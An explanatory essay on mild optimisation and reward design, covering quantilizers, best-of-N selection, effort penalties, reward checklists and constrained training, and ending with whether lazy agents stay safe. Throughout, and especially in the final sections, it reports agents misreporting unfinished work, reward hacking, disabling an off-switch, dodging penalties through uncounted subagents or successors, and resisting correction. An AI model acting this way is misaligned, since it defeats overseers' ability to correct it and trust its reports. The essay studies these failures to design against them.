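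The quantilizers compared less favourably with ordinary imitation. In the hopping task, a quantilizer that copied the top 1% of demonstrations did substantially better than an agent that copied all of them. In the other two tasks, a car on a hill and a pinball game, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than ordinary imitation. Taylor's guarantee applied only in pinball. The agents had only a few hundred or a few thousand demonstrations and copied them imperfectly, so these small tests are better evidence about the practical difficulties than about the theorem.

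### What a quantilizer gives up

The limit on harm also applies to benefits. If a person has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a cure for a disease, a quantilizer with q = 1% has at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance. It can do well at tasks that people sometimes do well, but it can't reliably do anything that people almost never do. Lowering q makes it more capable but weakens the guarantee to the same degree.

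The risk also adds up over many actions. With a one-in-a-million risk per action, ordinary behaviour has about a 1% chance of causing a disaster over 10,000 independent actions. If the quantilizer's risk per action is at the limit of one in ten thousand, its chance of causing a disaster over the same number of actions is about 63%.

The risk increases more when harm takes several unusual steps. Suppose a disaster needs three actions in a row, each of which a person takes one time in a thousand. The chance of all three is one in a billion. At q = 1%, each action can become a hundred times as likely, so the chance of all three can rise a millionfold, to one in a thousand.

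One reply is to quantilize over whole plans, so that the factor of 1/q applies only once and the guarantee covers the entire plan. But the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of situations the agent could face, which is why SatisfIA describes a naive version of this approach as unworkable in complex environments.

A quantilizer also needs a good distribution of ordinary actions. If ordinary behaviour is dangerous, the guarantee offers little protection. It is also not obvious how to train an agent to behave like a quantilizer. Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, call this an open problem in a reply to a reader.

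### Tests on current models

Developers can approximate a quantilizer without any training by sampling N answers from a model and taking the one with the highest proxy score. They call this *best-of-N*. An answer can be chosen only if it appears among the samples, and the chance of that is at most N times its chance of appearing in a single sample. The best of 100 samples therefore has the same limit on harm as a quantilizer with q = 1%.

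Developers often penalise a language model during training for drifting from its original behaviour. *Explained simply quantilizers* compares this penalty to quantilizing, but the penalty gives a weaker guarantee because it is an average over all answers. A few rare answers can become thousands of times more common without raising the average much.

Best-of-N still favours mistakes in the score. With many samples, the winner is increasingly likely to be an answer that the proxy overrates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* compares this to an auction, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. The paper recommends choosing less sharply, with each answer's chance proportional to

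e^(β × score)

At β = 10, an answer that scores 0.9 is chosen 73% of the time over one that scores 0.8. A larger β makes the choice closer to always taking the highest-scoring answer, and β = 0 makes it random. The paper also provides HedgeTune, a procedure for finding the setting with the highest true reward. It needs some answers with known true scores, so a designer has to be able to score at least a sample of answers accurately.

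In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried both kinds of selection on a robot model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The model proposed up to 75 short movements at a time, and a simulator predicted the result of each one and scored it for progress and safety. The researchers deliberately added errors to this simulator and tested a simulated robot on 60 tasks, with ten attempts at each. Without selection, the robot finished 43.8% of attempts safely and broke a safety rule in 10.3%.

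| Error in the scoring simulator | Best of 75: finished safely | Best of 75: broke a rule | Softer choice: finished safely | Softer choice: broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 7.8% | 53.0% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 9.5% | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| Noisy object positions | 44.5% | 9.8% | 45.8% | 8.2% |

The softer choice did better in every row, but the gains are modest. The table also makes it look better than it would be in practice, because each row uses a value of β that worked well for that error, and a designer wouldn't know in advance which error the simulator had.

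Selecting the best of 75 candidates helped on average, but in some tasks choosing from more candidates made results worse. In one group of human-safety tasks, raising the number of candidates from 30 to 75 lowered safe completion from 82% to 70%. Allowing only movements the simulator predicted to be safe did not solve the problem. With noisy object positions, unsafe choices under this rule rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. The simulator had predicted that these movements would be safe, so no filter based on its predictions could have caught them.

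*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes keeping best-of-N but lowering the score of any answer that looks unusual for the model. This resembles the way a quantilizer favours ordinary actions. It works only if good answers look ordinary by the measure used, and a brilliant solution may look as unusual as a cheat.

### Charging the agent for thinking

Megan Kinniment proposes another way to get mild optimisation in *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*. The agent still maximises its score, but the score includes a penalty for the computation it uses to decide what to do. Kinniment illustrates the effect with a ticket machine. Each ticket costs c and shows a random number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The player can buy any number of tickets but can cash in only the best one, for the amount printed on it.

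Suppose the best ticket so far is worth x. A new ticket beats it with probability 1 − x, and when it does, it is better by (1 − x)/2 on average. The expected gain from one more ticket is therefore (1 − x)²/2, and the player should stop when this is less than c, which happens when

x > 1 − √(2c)

| Cost of a ticket | Stop once the best exceeds | Tickets bought on average | Average value of the final ticket |
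|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 |
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 |
| 0.00005 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 |

If tickets are free, the player should keep buying until one shows exactly 1. If they cost more than 0.5 each, the player shouldn't buy any.

The tickets stand for plans that an agent could consider. An agent that loses points for each plan it examines will take the first one above a threshold, as a satisficer would, even though it is maximising its total score. The threshold follows from the points lost by searching, so the designer doesn't have to set it directly.

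Some training methods already penalize neural networks for computation. Length penalties on language models are similar, since much of the text they shorten is reasoning. But the experiments with those length penalties measured length and accuracy, so they don't show whether a model that reasons less also avoids extreme plans.

### How the charge could protect itself, and stop doing so

Kinniment expects any real measure of thinking to have loopholes. An agent could, for example, hand its thinking to another computer that the penalty on thinking doesn't cover. She argues that a flawed penalty might still make the agent less likely to find the loophole. If one plan in a thousand exploits such a loophole, and the agent stops after examining five plans on average, it will come across one of these plans in only about 0.5% of its decisions. An agent without the penalty would examine all the plans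 and find it.

This assumes the agent comes across plans at random. A capable agent that already knows about other computers might think of delegating first, in which case a short search offers no protection.

The protection can also disappear suddenly. Once the agent escapes the charge for thinking, it goes back to searching for the best possible plan at the next step. At a risk of 0.5% per decision, the chance of at least one escape over 500 decisions is about 92%. Partial escapes could have the same result, though more gradually at first. Each one reduces the charge, so the agent searches further and is more likely to find the next loophole. Kinniment warns that a small change in the size of the charge could therefore cause a sharp change in behaviour that would be hard to predict.

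A penalty on the computation an agent uses to decide would probably also apply to carrying out its plan, because the two are hard to separate in practice. This would favour simple plans over good ones, and on a hard enough task the agent's best choice would be to give up immediately. Kinniment doesn't expect a straightforward version to produce stable mild behaviour in real agents, and presents the idea as a direction for research.

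### What each option asks of a designer

| Option | What it requires | What it gives up | Use on current models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A score and a level that counts as enough | Any control over which acceptable plan the agent picks | Language models, for secondary qualities only |
| Target value | A model of the task and a hand-written decision rule | Certainty about any single attempt | None beyond small simulations |
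| Quantilizer | A safe distribution of ordinary actions | Results that people almost never achieve | Mostly through best-of-N |
| Softer choice among samples | A proxy score and some true scores to set the softness | Some of the benefit when the proxy is accurate | Language models and simulated robots |
| Charge for thinking | A complete count of the agent's computation | Thoroughness on hard tasks | Common for saving tokens, untested as a source of mildness |

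Sampling a few attempts and choosing among them is the easiest of these methods to try today, because it needs no new training. A few samples also provide most of the benefit. If the scores of ordinary attempts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of four averages 0.8 and the best of 100 averages 0.99. Choosing the best of four can make a rare harmful action at most four times as likely, compared with up to 100 times for the best of 100.

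## Testing an objective before and after training

All of these methods still need someone to write down a score, and a designer can find many of the mistakes in it before training starts. The earliest checks need only arithmetic.

### Scoring behaviour by hand

The designer first describes six complete attempts in plain words: doing nothing until time runs out, leaving by the quickest exit, faking success, succeeding normally, succeeding slowly on a hard task, and causing a serious accident. People who know the job rank these from best to worst before the designer calculates the score each would get under the objective. If the scores put any two attempts in a different order from the people's ranking, the objective is wrong.

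The next step is to turn the weights into exchange rates. Suppose a coding agent earns 1 for a repair and loses 0.01 for each step and 0.05 for each file it deletes by mistake. The penalty for deleting a file then equals the penalty for five steps, so the agent scores higher if it risks a user's file to save six steps. The result is bad if the designer would refuse that rate when it was proposed openly.

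Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, include both steps among eight checks for a reward. Failing any of the first four shows a fault:

- The reward encourages a way of behaving instead of an outcome, with no guarantee that this is harmless.
- It ranks two attempts differently from people.
- It accepts more risk than people would.
- It has a loophole that trained agents find.

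Failing any of the others is a warning:

- The reward leaves out an outcome that matters.
- It counts the same outcome twice.
- The designer tuned it by watching what agents learned.
- Its description omits the full reward, the discount factor, the length of a step or the conditions that end an attempt.

A charge for fuel can pass the first check because the owner pays for fuel. A penalty for changing lanes fails the check because it is advice about driving, and it would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian.

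### How published driving rewards fared

Knox and colleagues applied the checks to research on self-driving cars. For nine published reward functions, they could compare a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Seven gave the crash the higher score, though one of these was for a racing game. Another gave 5 points for every tenth of a second the car drove at the preferred speed and took away 10 for a collision, so a crash cancelled out about 0.2 seconds of driving.

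One of the two rewards that passed was for a car crossing an intersection. The car gains 1 for getting across, and loses 10 for a collision and 0.01 for each 0.2-second step.

| Attempt | Steps | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses safely in 4 seconds | 20 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| Waits until the 20-second limit | 100 | −1 |
| Crashes halfway across | 10 | −10 − 0.1 = −10.1 |

If p is the chance of crossing safely, driving and waiting score the same when

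0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

which gives p = 0.83. The car should therefore cross even if it has almost a one-in-six chance of crashing. The time cost accounts for much of this. Without it, the three scores would be 1, 0 and −10, and the car would need a 91% chance of crossing safely. To bring the acceptable risk down to one crash in 10,000 crossings, the designer would have to raise the collision penalty from 10 to about 18,000.

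None of the nine rewards required a car to crash less often than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, whose crash rate Knox and colleagues estimated roughly. The calculations involve guesses about distances and speeds and leave out discounting, so a designer should repeat them with the γ used in training. But the results are so far from acceptable that better guesses are unlikely to make them acceptable.

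One argument for small crash penalties is that, under a large one, a car that drives badly early in training may learn, correctly, that it should not drive at all. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves, much as the Solo12 team phased in its penalties. They also suggest expressing every term in money, which makes the trade-offs between them explicit. Even a small risk of death can be priced this way, since the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

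### What happens when people tune rewards by hand

Most designers adjust a reward, train an agent, look at the result and adjust again. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that 22 of 24 practitioners had designed their latest reward this way. They then watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning do it for an hour.

The task was a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Of the participants, 53% submitted a reward whose best policy did not carry out the task.

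The usual mistake was to reward each situation according to how good it seemed. One participant gave 0.3 per step for being hungry but not thirsty, since that is better than being both. Under this reward, the best policy was to stand at the water and keep drinking, which earns the 0.3 at almost every step. Adding up the reward for one attempt spent this way would have exposed the problem.

The share of valid rewards also fell with distance, from 83% when food and water were in adjacent corners to 47% when they were in opposite corners. A hand calculation should therefore cover the hardest version of the task as well as the typical one.

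Tuning also fitted rewards to a particular training method. Of 22 participants whose rewards could be checked for this, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one standard algorithm. In a separate experiment, changing only the discount factor from 0.8 to 0.99 turned a good reward into a poor one. Booth and colleagues studied a single toy task, so the proportions may not carry over to other tasks. Still, a designer who changes the algorithm or discount factor should run the tests again.

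Language models can now tune the reward. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* that earlier such systems relied on coarse signals such as the success rate, and often produced robots that reached the goal but ignored instructions about how to reach it. Their system analyses recordings of the robot, summarises what went wrong and rewrites the reward. This makes trial and error faster and better informed, but people still need to check the resulting formula.

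### During training

The designer needs a control run with the same settings but no effort penalty. In EvoTrainer, for example, the control branch provides the main evidence that the factor for turns caused the agents' collapse. A clear drop in success relative to the control is a bad result, even if the score looks good.

Along with the score, the designer should plot the success rate, the number of turns, the length of the output and the share of attempts the agent abandons. Verma reports a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and recommends checking each part of the reward separately and auditing the agent's behaviour when this happens. A steady drop in turns or tokens towards the minimum is another warning sign, even if the success rate has not yet fallen.

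Evaluators should report results for easy and hard tasks separately, because a penalty on effort usually lowers performance on the hard ones. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, sorted coding tasks by the length of the correct repair. Training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's results from 4.8% to 7.2% on the easiest group and from 1.8% to 9.6% on the hardest, a difference that an overall average would have hidden.

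They also found that a tight limit can make a model look unable to learn. The model's score on coding tasks was still 3% after training with at most 10 tool calls, but reached 22% with 40 calls and twice as much room for text.

Small tests can also mislead. Verma had to reorder a ranking based on 36 samples after expanding the test to 500. If an agent succeeds half the time, chance alone typically shifts its measured success rate by about 8 percentage points on 36 tasks and about 2 on 500.

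### After training

The designer should compare the agent's reports with a log that the tools generate automatically. Agents misreported most of the long reviews they left incomplete, so a convincing report is weak evidence that the work was done. A claimed check with no matching log entry is a bad result.

Some test tasks should be impossible, such as repairing a file that doesn't exist. The agent fails if it reports success or if it uses its whole budget before reporting that it can't do the task. Each impossible task should have a matching version that the agent can complete, as in *AGENTABSTAIN*.

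The effort count has to include work done by subagents and users as well as by the agent itself. If an agent's own use falls from 100,000 tokens to 40,000 but its subagents now use 80,000, the total has risen by 20,000. The designer should also record how many minutes users spend answering questions and finishing the job.

A designer can test whether an agent responds to the penalty on effort by changing it. If the agent can observe the penalty per step, the designer can divide it by ten and check for longer attempts on tasks where the extra steps now add more reward than the penalty takes away. If the agent's behaviour doesn't change, it has probably learned a fixed habit.

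### Letting training set the weight

A designer who keeps failing these tests may have the wrong kind of objective instead of the wrong weight. It is often easier to name an acceptable success rate than a price for effort. The objective then becomes a *constraint*, which is to use the least effort that still achieves the required rate. Training maximises

μ × (success rate − required rate) − effort

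and adjusts the multiplier μ as it goes:

new μ = old μ + step size × (required rate − measured success rate)

with μ never below zero. While the agent succeeds too rarely, μ grows and success matters more. Once it exceeds the required rate, μ shrinks and saving effort matters more.

Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, tested this on a simulated four-legged robot, with forward speed in place of the success rate. The table shows the results for a required speed of 0.5 metres per second. The agents with fixed weights received no extra reward for going faster than that.

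| Weight on power | Average speed (metres per second) | Power penalty (watts) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.00 | 61 |
| 0.001 | 0.63 | 251 |
| 0.0003 | 0.63 | 333 |
| 0.0001 | 0.76 | 808 |
| Set by the constraint | 0.55 | 143 |

The largest weight made the robot stand still, and the others made it overshoot. At a required speed of 0.1, however, a fixed weight of 0.001 came as close to the target as the constraint did and used less power.

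A constraint on the average success rate can hide failures, since an agent can reach 90% by completing every easy task and skipping the hardest 10%. Bohez and colleagues let the multiplier vary with the robot's situation for a similar reason. A simpler remedy for task success is to require a separate success rate for each level of difficulty. If the agent can't reach a required rate, the multiplier μ keeps growing and the effort penalty stops mattering. If the grader accepts faked results, faking them is the way to meet the constraint that takes the least effort.

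When the resource itself is limited, as a battery is, the designer can reverse the constraint and ask for the best performance within a budget. The weight λ on effort then follows

new λ = old λ + step size × (measured effort − budget)

Wang, Tao and Liu (2026), in *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, compared a power budget with no effort cost and with a fixed weight on effort, for three simulated vehicles on four tasks each. Power use was lowest with the budget in all 12 cases. The fixed weight increased power use in six of them. When one vehicle had to hover in place, it used 1,908 watts and succeeded 71% of the time with no effort cost, compared with 2,029 watts and 18% with the fixed weight, and 751 watts and 56% with the budget. A budget therefore limits effort but doesn't protect the success rate. The comparison is unfair to fixed weights,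 because the fixed-weight version rewarded small motor commands, while the budget applied to actual power.

The same idea works for text. *Leash* (2025) adjusts a length penalty this way and reports about 60% fewer tokens with accuracy preserved on two language models. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) shortens the length budget as long as the model meets a minimum performance level. In a comparison run, *When Rewards Disagree* (2026) raises the weight at each training step by 0.01 times the relative excess over the target length, so an average of 3,000 tokens against a target of 2,500 adds 0.002. Under GRPO, these multipliers may have less control than they appear to, because the group comparison can cancel the weight.

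### Treating the written reward as evidence

A constraint still takes the designer's formula literally. In *inverse reward design*, the agent treats the formula as a clue to what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, give each candidate for the true reward a probability:

P(candidate | written reward) ∝ P(candidate) × e^(β × V) ÷ Z

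V is the score the candidate reward would give to the behaviour that the written reward produces in training. β represents how good the designer is at writing rewards, and Z adjusts for how well other written rewards would have scored. Two candidates that favour the same behaviour in training are about equally likely, whichever one the designer wrote.

Their example is a robot that meets lava after its designer thought only of grass, dirt and a target. A robot that follows the written reward may drive straight through the lava, while one that plans for the worst of all the plausible rewards goes around it. Booth and colleagues' results support the premise, since many of their participants wrote rewards that worked only in the easier layouts.

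An effort cost raises the same uncertainty. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, and every training task took about 30 steps at a cost of 0.01 each. The agent would have attempted the same tasks at a cost of 0.001. If it then meets a 300-step task with a 90% chance of success, attempting it scores −2.1 at the first cost and 0.6 at the second. An agent that plans for the worst case would decline the task, so this kind of caution can also produce an idle agent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava, and they expect follow-up questions to the designer to be important. The method suits agents that will meet unforeseen situations and can ask the designer questions. It also needs a list of candidate rewards that includes something close to the true one, and it was tested only in small grid worlds.

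Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, choose the policy with the best worst case:

max over policies of (min over plausible rewards of the expected return)

One method treats a reward as plausible if it has a given correlation with the written reward under a reference policy. In five test environments, this method had better worst-case returns than an earlier one. However, the designer has to estimate the correlation, and the data set no limit on how bad an action might be if the reference policy never takes it.

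### Learning from comparisons

People can often recognise a good attempt without being able to write a formula for it. They can compare pairs of attempts, and a neural network can learn a reward r that predicts their choices. The usual model is

chance of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

so people should choose an attempt that scores 1 point higher about 73% of the time. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes fitting such a model as common practice. In robotics, *Residual Reward Models* (2025) starts from a hand-written reward and uses people's choices to correct it, which makes sense when the designer trusts most of the formula.

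Comparisons work well for qualities such as clarity or smooth movement. To judge effort, people need to see the log and the bill as well as the result, or they will reward work that only looks complete. The learned reward is still a proxy. *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and Abate, 2024) shows that it can predict well on its own data and still produce a poor policy, because training moves the agent towards behaviour that the data didn't cover. The hand-scored attempts are therefore just as useful for checking a learned reward.

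### What these tests miss

If nobody thinks of an outcome, it will be missing from both the formula and the ranking. An agent that recognises tests, or has learned to please graders, may behave well only when tested. Tests also miss rare failures. After 500 deliveries without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 0.6%.

### A checklist for a delivery robot

Suppose a company is training a robot to carry parcels around a large campus. The first draft of the robot's objective gives 1 point when the parcel hatch opens at a door, and subtracts 0.001 points each second and 2 points for hitting a person. An attempt ends when the hatch opens, the robot gives up or hits someone, or 1,200 seconds have passed. There is no discounting. The revised version gives 1 point only when the recipient enters a code, and subtracts 0.0002 points each second and 20,000 points for hitting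 a person.

| Behaviour | Draft score | Revised score |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers in 300 seconds | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Attempts a hard delivery: 900 seconds, 80% chance of success | −0.10 | 0.62 |
| Gives up at the depot | 0 | 0 |
| Stands still until time runs out | −1.20 | −0.24 |
| Opens the hatch at the wrong door after 60 seconds | 0.94 | −0.01 |
| Hits a person after 150 seconds | −2.15 | about −20,000 |

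1. **Compare the rankings.** Under the draft, the wrong door beats a real delivery and giving up beats a hard one. The revised scores put both pairs in the right order.
2. **Work out the exchange rates.** Under the draft, a shortcut that saves 100 seconds is worth taking unless it adds more than a 3.4% risk of hitting someone. The revised limit is about one in a million. A 300-second delivery is now worth attempting only if the risk is below about one in 21,000, so the company trains in simulation and raises the collision penalty gradually.
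3. **Run a control without the time cost.** Success on easy deliveries is 97% in the control and 96% with the cost, but on hard ones it is 81% and 62%. If hard deliveries are a tenth of the total, overall success falls by less than three points and hides the problem. The revised objective favours attempting them, so the fault lies in the training, and the robot needs more practice on hard routes before the time cost reaches full strength.
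4. **Check reports against the log.** The company compares 500 reported deliveries with the recipients' codes and the robot's recorded position. A single false report means finding out how the robot got credit for it.
5. **Include impossible deliveries.** Twenty parcels have addresses that don't exist, and twenty similar ones have real addresses. The robot should report the first group as undeliverable within five minutes and deliver the second.
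6. **Add up everyone's time.** The robot saves 50 seconds by stopping at the kerb, which is worth 0.01. The recipient walks for two minutes, which costs 0.12 if a person's time is worth five times the robot's. The saving is really a loss of 0.11, and the objective needs a charge for the recipient's time.
7. **Change the price of time.** The robot receives the price as an input. At 0.0002 per second, it should decline a 900-second delivery with a 10% chance of success, because the time costs 0.18. At 0.00002 the time costs 0.018, and it should go. If it declines both, it has learned to avoid long trips whatever they cost.

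## Whether low effort would keep a very capable agent safe

If the delivery robot avoids long trips, the company can correct its objective and retrain it, as long as the robot can't stop the company. Many AI safety researchers worry about agents capable enough to resist correction, for example by copying themselves to other computers or by gathering money and influence. Resisting takes effort, so some people have proposed making such agents lazy. Critics reply that a clever enough lazy agent would get something else to do the work for it.

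### Proposals for a lazy agent

*Laziness in AI* (Henage, 2022) starts from the standard worry that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to seek more computing power, more money and protection against shutdown, because they would help it achieve that goal. This applies even if the AI is no more intelligent than a person. Most people don't behave like this. Henage attributes the difference to motivation, because people like comfort, avoid hard work and mostly do what everyone else is doing.

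He suggests penalising hard work harshly, especially immediate hard work. At any time, half of the agent's remaining utility (the total it tries to maximise) depends on staying below a set level of work for the next hour. An agent that stays below that level secures 50% of the utility by the end of the first hour, 75% by the end of the second and 87.5% by the end of the third.

If the task reward is fixed, this restraint soon weakens. Suppose the job is worth 0.1 on the same scale and needs an hour of hard work. Working hard puts 0.5 at risk in the first hour, 0.25 in the second, 0.125 in the third and 0.0625 in the fourth. Only the last amount is less than the job is worth, so the schedule delays the hard work by three hours. If the task reward shrank at the same rate, the restraint would stay constant, but the agent would never do this job.

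Readers of Henage's post suggested other versions. One reader proposed penalizing the energy each plan needs. For an agent that values smiles, saying friendly things to people takes much less energy than wiring up their facial muscles. The same reader suggested penalizing the computation spent on planning, since people can more easily understand and react to simple plans. Another reader proposed giving the agent a strong preference for immediate reward, so that if it had bad intentions, it would act on them too early to succeed.

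A separate proposal rewards the agent for going dormant. At each time step the reward is 1 if the task is complete and the agent is passive, and 0 otherwise. Any further action needs a person's permission. The agent gets no reward if it idles from the start, and it gets more if it finishes sooner. But it also gains from anything that keeps it dormant. If a user wakes it for a new task that takes 40 steps, it loses 40 points. Before going dormant, it could make interruptions harder or leave a second agent to guard the finished work. The designer would have to enforce the dormancy by other means, which the proposal lists as a remaining challenge.

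Some people who doubt that AI will cause human extinction expect laziness to appear without anyone designing it. Computation is expensive, so developers favour models that get the same result with less of it, and training rewards any shortcut the graders miss. On this view, the typical misaligned agent will behave like an office worker who pretends to be busy. Taking over the world is extremely difficult and risky, so an agent with modest aims should do better in training than one that spends resources planning a takeover. A terrorist who asked a lazy agent for a biological weapon might also get a convincing show of effort and a weapon that barely worked. Lazy agents could still do great harm if governments put them in charge of important programmes, because every measure of success might rise while the results got worse.

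This argument works best for agents that save effort by bluffing. It is less reassuring about an agent that can do something drastic with very little effort.

### The harder-working servant

In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares ask readers to imagine someone who hates doing more work than necessary. This person seems safe until they can create a much harder-working servant. A lazy AI could do the same with a *successor agent*, another agent that it builds, starts or hands its work to.

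A small model shows when this saves effort. Let c be the agent's effort on each task, N the number of tasks it expects, and K the one-off effort of creating a successor. Delegation wins when

N > K ÷ c

If c is 1 and K is 1,000, creating a successor is worthwhile only for more than 1,000 tasks, so an agent with a single short job has no reason to create one.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that a more capable mind gets more done with the same effort. In the model, greater ability lowers K, and at K = 10 delegation takes less effort after ten tasks. However, greater ability should also lower c, and if K and c fell in proportion, the threshold would stay at 1,000 tasks. The argument therefore holds only if creating successors gets easier faster than ordinary work does. This is plausible for an agent that can start a copy of an existing model with one command.

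As a lazy agent becomes more capable, it can also make large changes with little effort. Yudkowsky and Soares describe asking people who say they have no vast ambitions whether a perfectly reliable genie could talk them into wiping out malaria. Someone who would never spend a lifetime fighting malaria might well say yes, because their laziness had limited what they did without making them easily satisfied.

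The model so far ignores the danger that the successor turns on its maker. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that this danger gives an AI the same reason for caution that people have. Nobody has a reliable way to make a more capable system share its creator's goals, so an AI that builds one may end up with a powerful competitor. elifland and niplav, in *Successor alignment*, use their title as the name for this problem. If the successor has a probability r of costing its maker an amount V, delegation wins when

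N > (K + r × V) ÷ c

With K = 1,000, c = 1, a 10% risk and a loss of 50,000, the threshold rises from 1,000 tasks to 6,000.

Salib's argument is about successors more capable than their makers, but the servant in the story only has to work harder. An agent could copy itself without the penalty on effort, or run the same program on more computers. It would have better reason to trust the copy than an unfamiliar design. An agent that cares about little besides saving effort may also have little to lose, which would make V small.

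A designer could respond by charging the agent for the successor's work. Suppose the successor uses the same effort per task as its maker, and the agent pays for a share f of it. Delegation then wins when

N > K ÷ ((1 − f) × c)

| Share of the successor's work charged to the agent | Tasks needed if K = 1,000 and c = 1 | Tasks needed if K = 10 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 10 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 20 |
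| 90% | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100% | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |

Counting all of a successor's work as the agent's own effort removes the gain from delegating, however easy the successor is to create. Delegation can still be worthwhile if the successor needs less effort per task than its maker, but then it lowers the total effort. Counting only most of the work postpones the problem, and a more capable agent can cancel the delay by creating successors with less effort.

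### Whose work counts

Developers already penalise agents for delegating work when that work costs money. *ToolOrchestra* (2025) describes a small language model that delegates work to tools and larger models. Its training rewarded correct answers, low cost and low delay. On a test of tool use, the small model called GPT-5 in about 40% of steps and did better than an agent that used a large model for every step. *AOrchestra* (2026) subtracts a penalty that can include tokens, tool calls, delay or money.

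Other systems leave much of the work out of their step counts. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a measure called "critical steps". At each stage, it counts the main agent's steps and those of the subagent that takes longest. If the main agent uses one step to start ten subagents and each works for 20 steps, they take 201 steps in total but the count is 21. This is a sensible measure for the designers' goal of fast answers, but in this example it omits 90% of the subagents' work. *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that subagents made the system 3 to 4.5 times faster and that Moonshot did not disclose how much processing and memory the subagents used.

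Even with this discount, *Kimi K2.5* reports that the main agent tended to settle into working alone. The developers countered this with a reward for starting subagents, but the agent could earn it by starting many subagents without dividing the task sensibly, so they added a reward for finished subtasks. They reduced both rewards to zero over the course of training. An agent therefore doesn't automatically use subagents just because their work isn't counted. But this agent learned by trial and error, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind one that can foresee the saving without having tried delegating.

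Research on *impact measures*, which are penalties for changing the world too much, ran into the same difficulty. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, penalise an agent for changing its own ability to achieve a set of auxiliary goals:

penalty = sum over the goals of |ability after the action − ability after doing nothing|

Breaking a vase, for example, affects every goal that involves the vase. In small grid worlds, this penalty prevented side effects such as irreversibly pushing a crate into a corner, and it worked with as few as five randomly generated goals. The version that learned by trial and error still failed one test by disabling its off-switch.

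*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Stuart Armstrong, 2020) shows how an agent could avoid the penalty by building a subagent. In the example, a blue button earns the task reward and a red button stands for an auxiliary goal. The agent programs the subagent to do nothing for two turns and then act freely. During those turns the agent could still walk to the red button as quickly as before, so its measured ability hasn't changed. From then on the agent does nothing. If the penalty compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, the agent incurs no further penalty, whatever the subagent does.

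If the penalty compares the world with one in which the agent had never acted, the subagent faces some restrictions. Armstrong found that a limit on losing power still works in this case, because an agent that gives its only pair of legs to a subagent it can't control is penalised for no longer being able to reach the red button. A limit on gaining power fails. In one layout, the agent has to take a long corridor to stay at least eight squares from the red button, but a subagent can take the short corridor past it because the penalty counts only the agent's own ability.

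The loophole requires the agent to give up some control. If the agent could make the subagent press the red button by shouting an order, the subagent's position would count towards the agent's own ability. A penalty like this therefore favours subagents that don't take orders, which is worrying if the penalty was meant to keep people in control.

The designer could try to count the subagent's abilities too, but would first have to define a subagent. Armstrong replaces his subagent with a boulder that rolls past the red button. It makes no sense to ask how quickly the boulder could reach the button if it decided to, and the same is true of a robot hard-wired to go straight ahead. Measuring effort also requires deciding what counts as a subagent. A thermostat and a program that runs every night both do work for whoever installs them, but few designers would count either as a successor.

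Penalizing all work, no matter who or what does it, would avoid the need for the definition, but people's work would then count too, and the agent could reduce its penalty by keeping them from working. A reader of Armstrong's post saw a similar danger in simplifying the impact penalty by removing the comparison with doing nothing, since the agent could then have a reason to stop people from becoming too capable.

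A company could probably count nearly all the effort spent inside its own systems, because it can log every call to a model. An experiment could give an agent two helpers, one whose work counts towards the agent's effort and one whose work doesn't, and then raise the penalty on effort. If the agent turned to the uncounted helper without having practised this in training, that would be evidence from a real system for the successor argument. A good result would not apply to an agent that can obtain computers its developers don't know about.

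### Whether a low-effort design would last

An agent able to change its own program might not need a separate servant. Armstrong made this argument about satisficers, which accept anything above a threshold, in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). A maximiser always makes the choice with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so

expected utility with a maximiser ≥ expected utility with a satisficer

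Any plan that meets the satisficer's threshold will still meet it if the satisficer first rewrites itself as a maximiser and the maximiser carries out the plan. If the plan is complicated and the rewrite is simple, rewriting itself may be easier.

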